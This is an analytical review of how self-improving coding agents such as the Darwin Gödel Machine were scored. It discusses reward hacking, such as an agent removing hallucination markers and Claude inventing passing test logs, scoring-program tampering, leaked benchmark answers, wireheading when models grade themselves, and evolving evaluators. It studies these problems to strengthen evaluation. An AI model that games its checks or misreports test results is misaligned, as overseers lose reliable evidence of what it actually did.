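An agent's code can mislead a reader. The last agent, for example, has a rule that penalises solutions with unusually high scores, apparently to avoid choosing a lucky result. When the researchers replayed the rule on the agent's past runs, they found that it had never changed which solution the agent chose. From the code alone, a reviewer might well have credited the rule with the fall in reward hacking.

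The same agent also changed how one task was scored. The scoring program crashed on all its test cases whenever one of them failed, and the agent added a patch to prevent this. Srikanth and colleagues make a convincing case that the patch is a repair, since one failure should not cancel every other result. But changing what happens when a test fails is also a typical form of tampering, so a reviewer has to understand the scoring program to tell whether a change like this is a repair or tampering.

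In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues extend the DGM's record-keeping. They log all prompts, tool calls, outputs, code changes, failures and results, and have released the logs so that others can audit them. They also keep separate test tasks away from the agents, though they note that this does not stop agents from gaming the training tasks. But they warn that self-improving systems could change "far more rapidly than humans can audit or interpret", and that safeguards such as sandboxing may become impractical as the systems grow more capable.

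They also put less weight on transparency than the DGM paper did in 2025. In their appendix on evaluation gaming, they recommend varied tests that researchers replace periodically, additional measures, held-out tasks and human oversight. They conclude that as these systems become more powerful, safety will depend increasingly on how reliable the scores that guide them are, and not only on whether people can see what the system has changed.

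## Where the scores got their evidence, and whether the coding results are affected

The hallucination score depended on a log that the agent's own code wrote, so several critics were right to object that the researchers had fed an agent's own log into its reward. That objection doesn't apply to the coding scores in the main experiments, which came from running the benchmark's own tests on the patch, the code change that the agent submitted. Node 114 came from a separate run, so neither it nor its trick could have entered the archives that the coding results came from.

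The prompt that Zhang and colleagues gave o1 confirms this for SWE-bench. In it, they describe the results as coming from the benchmark's "official private tests" and state that the agent could not see those tests while it worked. Consistent with this, the public code repository keeps each benchmark's evaluation code in its own folder, apart from the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues write that they based the evaluation code on the benchmarks' own repositories.

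| | Hallucination score | Coding score |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers wanted to know | Whether Claude makes up tool calls | Whether the agent's code solves the task |
| Evidence | The session log | The patch |
| What judges the evidence | Hidden checking functions | The benchmark's private tests |
| Direct effect of an invented test log | Lowers the score, if the log contains markers | None |
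| Effect of removing the markers | Raises the score | None |

An agent controls its patch as completely as its log, but the patch is what the researchers wanted to judge. An agent that changes its patch until it passes the private tests has usually fixed the bug, while changing the log format does not change what Claude did. Hiding the checking functions kept agents from reading the rule but did not protect the log.

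Invented test results probably lowered the coding scores, if they had any effect. The best SWE-bench agent makes several attempts at a task and asks another model to choose among them. An invented log could lead that model to choose a worse patch, which would be more likely to fail the private tests.

The coding score also has a weakness, because the tests have to run the patched code and a patch could in principle interfere with them. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired version of a newer coding benchmark, reports exploits that work when grading takes place inside the agent's sandbox.

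The agents may also have been able to look up answers. According to the description of its command-line tool, the starting agent has no internet access but can install common Linux and Python packages from a mirror, a local copy of a public download site. Django is a Python package, and its later releases contain the official fixes for the Django tasks in SWE-bench. If the mirror carried those releases, an agent could have installed a newer Django and copied the fix. Zhang and colleagues report no such case, but a reader could check by searching the published logs for package downloads.

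### The tasks behind the coding results

Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people had screened to make sure they were solvable. Testing every agent on all 500 would have cost too much, so most working agents attempted only 60. An agent that solved over 40% of these and ranked among the archive's top two attempted another 140.

The scores of 20.0% for the starting agent and 50.0% for the best agent almost certainly come from the full 200 tasks. According to the paper's list, 153 of these come from Django, 25 from the documentation tool Sphinx and 22 from the astronomy library Astropy, so the scores mostly reflect performance on Django.

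The DGM's 50.0% score is believable for the model it used. OpenHands with CodeAct, a hand-built agent that also ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks. It was the best open-source agent that the SWE-bench team had checked by April 2025. A DGM agent that scored 80% with the same model would have looked suspicious, as node 114's perfect score did.

Polyglot was much cheaper to run. Each agent first attempted ten tasks, and those that solved more than 40% went on to a random subset of 50. The agents ran on OpenAI's o3-mini and got one try per task without seeing private test results. The public Polyglot leaderboard allows a second try after feedback from the tests. The score on the 50 tasks rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. Zhang and colleagues then ran only the starting agent and the best agent on the whole benchmark, and they scored 14.2% and 30.7% respectively.

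### How choosing a winner inflates its score

The best Polyglot agent therefore scored more than seven points lower on the full benchmark than on the subset. The starting agent scored almost the same on both, so the subset was not easier in general. We should expect a drop like this when researchers pick the highest scorer among many agents and report the score they used to pick it.

An agent's score on 50 tasks reflects both its ability and its luck. If an agent solves each task with probability p, the standard deviation of its score on n tasks is

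√(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.307 and n = 50, the standard deviation of a score is 6.5 percentage points. Suppose the archive held five agents that each had a true solve rate of 30.7%. The best of their five scores would on average be about 1.16 standard deviations above the true rate, or 38.3%. This is close to the reported 38.0%, even though no agent in the example cheated or was better than the others.

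The formula slightly overstates the effect of luck, because all the agents attempted the same tasks and some of those tasks are nearly always solved or nearly always failed. But the DGM's selection also favours agents that happen to suit the subset. The model that proposes changes reads logs of failed attempts at the same tasks that later determine the score, so an edit can be a general improvement and still help more with these tasks than with others.

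The full run can be used to estimate how much of the gain remains on exercises outside the subset. The best agent solved 30.7% of Polyglot's 225 exercises, or 69. If it again solved the 19 it had solved in the subset, it solved 50 of the other 175, or 28.6%. The same calculation gives 14.3% for the starting agent. The DGM had used only nine of those 175 exercises, in its ten-task check, so by this estimate the success rate doubled on tasks that the DGM had barely used to choose the agent.

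The three repeat runs on Polyglot had a mean score of 40.7%. With 50 tasks per run, only scores of 38%, 42% and 42% fit this mean and the reported standard deviation. The scores are close to each other, but they are still inflated because each belongs to the best-scoring agent in its own run.

There is no SWE-bench run on all 500 tasks to compare. Luck matters less with the larger sample of 200 tasks, where the standard deviation is about 3.5 points. Choosing the best of ten equally good agents would add about five points by chance. Even after subtracting that, the best agent would have solved more than twice as many tasks as the starting agent.

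Wang and colleagues reran the DGM with other models as a baseline for their own system. On the 60 SWE-bench tasks, with GPT-5 editing the agents and GPT-5 mini running them, the score rose from 40.0% to 53.3%, or from 24 tasks to 32. On Polyglot, with Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder models, it rose from 20.3% to 27.1%, which fits 12 and 16 tasks out of 59. So another group also found gains, but eight tasks and four tasks are small differences, and Wang and colleagues chose the DGM's winner by its average on those same tasks.

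For their own system, they chose the final agent more cautiously. They treated an agent's true success rate as uncertain and ranked agents by a low percentile of its plausible values. Using the fifth percentile, an agent that solved 6 of 10 tasks gets about 35%, while one that solved 100 of 200 gets about 44%, so the agent with the lower average ranks higher. This makes a lucky score on few tasks much less likely to decide the result.

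Their best agent improved from 53.2% to 61.4% on the SWE-bench tasks used in its search. It also improved from 34.8% to 40.1% on 207 tasks from a related set that the search had never used, a gain about two-thirds as large in percentage points. These results and the DGM's Polyglot results both suggest that the improvements are real but smaller than the headline gains.

### Transfer to other models and benchmarks

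Zhang and colleagues tested whether their best agents also did better with other language models and on the other benchmark. If the DGM had found a trick that worked only on one model or one set of tests, the gain should have disappeared.

| Where the agent evolved | Test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Same 200 tasks, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Same 200 tasks, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
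| SWE-bench | Full Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Full Polyglot, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Full Polyglot, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The best evidence against narrow gaming is that an agent evolved only on Python bug reports scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which has exercises in six languages. That is nearly as good as the 30.7% scored by the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. Knowledge of Django's tests, or a copied Django release, would be useless for a Rust exercise, whereas better file editing and repeated attempts would help with both bug reports and exercises.

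The largest gain came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it is harder to interpret. The starting agent did slightly worse with this newer model than with the older one, which suggests that something in the agent's program, plausibly its crude file editor, held the model back. Removing such an obstacle is a real improvement, but the 40-point gain is partly due to the poor starting point.

The tests in the other direction are weaker. The agent that evolved on Polyglot solved nine more of 200 SWE-bench tasks than the starting agent, a difference that could easily be luck. With the two Claude models, it solved only about three more exercises out of 225. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these gains also generalise across models. A more cautious reading is that the changes mostly helped o3-mini with things that Claude could already do.

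They also ran the DGM on Polyglot's Python tasks alone. The resulting agent did about as well on other languages as one that had evolved on all the languages, so the improvements do not seem tied to one programming language.

Only changing the benchmark tests for overfitting to tasks. When the model was changed, the SWE-bench agent attempted the same 200 tasks on which the DGM had selected it. Neither change would reveal a trick that works on any benchmark that grades code by running tests, though such a trick is unlikely because the edits behind the best agents are simple. Neither change can correct for flawed tasks in SWE-bench, which the starting and evolved agents both face.

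### SWE-bench's later troubles

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* described the set as "increasingly contaminated", meaning that tasks or solutions had got into models' training data. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-written code, every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. By September 2026, the top score on vals.ai's public leaderboard was 97.0%, and vals.ai had archived the benchmark as saturated.

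OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or one in six of the whole benchmark. Such tests lower scores, because an agent could write a correct patch and get no credit. Since o1 would then read the log of that failure, some of the DGM's proposals may have tried to fix problems the agent did not have.

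Other faults, such as weak tests, raise scores. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of programming with AI, cites an audit of the 30 top SWE-bench agents in which about one in five "solved" patches was wrong but passed because the tests were weak. If the same fraction applied to both DGM agents, their scores would fall from 20% and 50% to 16% and 40%, and the gain would shrink from 30 points to 24. The fraction may differ between the two agents, because a search that rewards passing the tests may gradually favour patches that pass without being right. This could happen without anyone intending it, even if each code change in the lineage looked sensible.

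The text of some tasks gave away the answer. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Aleithan and colleagues, who screened successful patches by hand and found that the bug report or its comments contained the solution for 32.67% of them. That study predates the DGM, so the problem existed when Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments. They acknowledged that language models had probably been trained on SWE-bench, and they used Polyglot partly because it was less likely to be in the training data.

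Contamination probably affects the best agent's 50% score more than the 30-point gain. The starting agent and the best agent used the same frozen model, so both had access to the same memorised fixes. A better program might still help the model use them, for example by letting it enter a fix without rewriting a whole file. The OpenAI audit tested leading models of early 2026, so it does not show how much Claude 3.5 Sonnet had memorised.

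SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark OpenAI recommended as a replacement, soon had problems too. OpenAI reported that the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and then audited the benchmark. According to *Beyond Passing Tests*, an audit found models using leaked solutions and hidden evaluation information, and the models scored "substantially worse" once the auditors removed these. So a coding score based on private tests is also vulnerable if the agent can access the answers.

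### When a model's own grade is its reward

In the hallucination experiment, the agent did not choose its score but did write the record the score was based on, so the experiment falls between an independent test and a self-assessment. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, studied the extreme case, in which a model assigns its own reward. Wireheading means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. The name comes from experiments in which rats kept stimulating their own brains through electrodes and ignored food.

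Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on judging whether film reviews were positive, single-digit arithmetic, and one-sentence news summaries. Each training run lasted 500 rounds under one of three conditions:

- **Control:** the reward was an external measure of how good the answer was.
- **Honest:** the model also graded its own answer, but the reward ignored that grade.
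- **Selfgrade:** the model's grade was the reward.

The honest and selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them came from the link between grade and reward. On summaries, Llama's reward in the selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, while measured quality was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. The gap between grade and quality reached about 0.92 on summaries but only about 0.20 on film reviews, where an answer is clearly right or wrong.

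When the grade had no effect on reward, the models overrated their summaries by less, but still by about 0.55. A false report of success therefore does not require an incentive, which fits the finding that Claude made up passing tests that earned it nothing.

Africa and Ting also prove more generally that an agent maximizes its reward by cheating at every step if some action always produces the maximum reward of 1, whatever the state of the task, and honest work earns at most r, where r is less than 1. Cheating once then gains at least 1 − r over working honestly once, even if the agent behaves optimally afterwards, because it can collect the maximum at every later step in either case.

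Removing the markers comes close to being such an action in the DGM, since it secured the hallucination point on every task. But an honest agent could in principle also have scored 2.0, and node 96's 1.67 was only the best honest result the researchers reported. The proof also describes what an ideal reward-maximiser would do, not how soon a search would find that action. The experiment also differs from the DGM because training changed the models' weights, while Claude's stayed frozen. Africa and Ting warn that larger models might resist grade inflation or do it more subtly.

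One proposed remedy is to build systems in which the agent cannot control the reward signal. The DGM's coding score largely met that standard, but its hallucination score did not.

### Evaluators that change during the run

A fixed, independent test still has limits, as SWE-bench's history shows. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, the Cambridge-led system in which evaluators evolve along with the agents, addresses the problem of a test that the agents have outgrown. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, divide a run into periods called epochs and allow the evaluators to change only between them:

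1. Within an epoch, a frozen evaluator, itself an AI agent, scores the other agents' work, so that all scores are comparable.
2. Meanwhile the system develops rival evaluators and tests them on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as real decisions to accept or reject papers.
3. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the current evaluator only if its cautious estimate on those examples is higher. The estimate is the same kind of low percentile that Wang and colleagues use.
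4. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, and the new one rescores old work when the search needs it.

The fixed examples, which the researchers call the anchor, limit how far the evaluators can drift. If each evaluator's accuracy, as estimated on the anchor, is within η of its true accuracy, a replacement can be at most 2η less accurate than the evaluator it replaces. For example, if the estimates are within two percentage points, a replacement can be at most four points less accurate.

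Iacob and colleagues also separate the tasks that the DGM mixed together. They show the agent that proposes changes only the results from training tasks, use a second set of tasks to decide which agents and evaluators advance, and hold back a third set until the end of the search. Scores on the third set avoid the inflation that affected the DGM's Polyglot result.

On DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark, the system added an evolving code reviewer to the usual tests. Its best coder passed 82.1% of the held-out tasks, against 75.0% for a similar system with fixed evaluators. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with little reasoning per step. The percentages are consistent with 92 and 84 passes out of 112, a modest difference. The gap on Polyglot was smaller, 71.7% against 69.9%, though the search used fewer tokens, the pieces of text that models process and developers pay for.

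The results are harder to trust where no test exists. The higher acceptance rates for papers are averages over a panel of four AI reviewers. One accepted 5% of the best evolved writer's papers and another accepted 86%, so the average depends heavily on which reviewers are on the panel. In mathematics, the best evolved prover had a mean score of 4.33 out of 7, against 4.07 for a hand-designed system. When the researchers left their own evolved grader out of the panel, the prover scored 4.03 and the hand-designed system 4.08.

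The researchers also found that fixed AI reviewers accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. They collected the AI-written papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted and rewarded its successors for rejecting them. The new reviewer accepted AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates and still agreed with the known decisions 80% of the time. This method counters a bias that the researchers already know about.

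The DGM's problem could return because the coder and the reviewer share much of their code. In the DeepSWE run, 83% of the accepted edits changed shared parts. A single edit could therefore make the reviewer more lenient towards the coder's work, though the evaluator stays frozen within an epoch and has to do well on the anchor to be promoted. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the anchor also ties the evaluators to what it can already measure, and that their results are early and come from short runs.

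For the experiment on made-up tool use, an anchor could be a set of logs in which people had labelled every invented call, stored where no agent could edit it. A checking function chosen for its accuracy on those logs might recognise invented calls without any markers. But it would still read logs that the agent's program wrote, so the researchers would also have to record tool calls outside that program.
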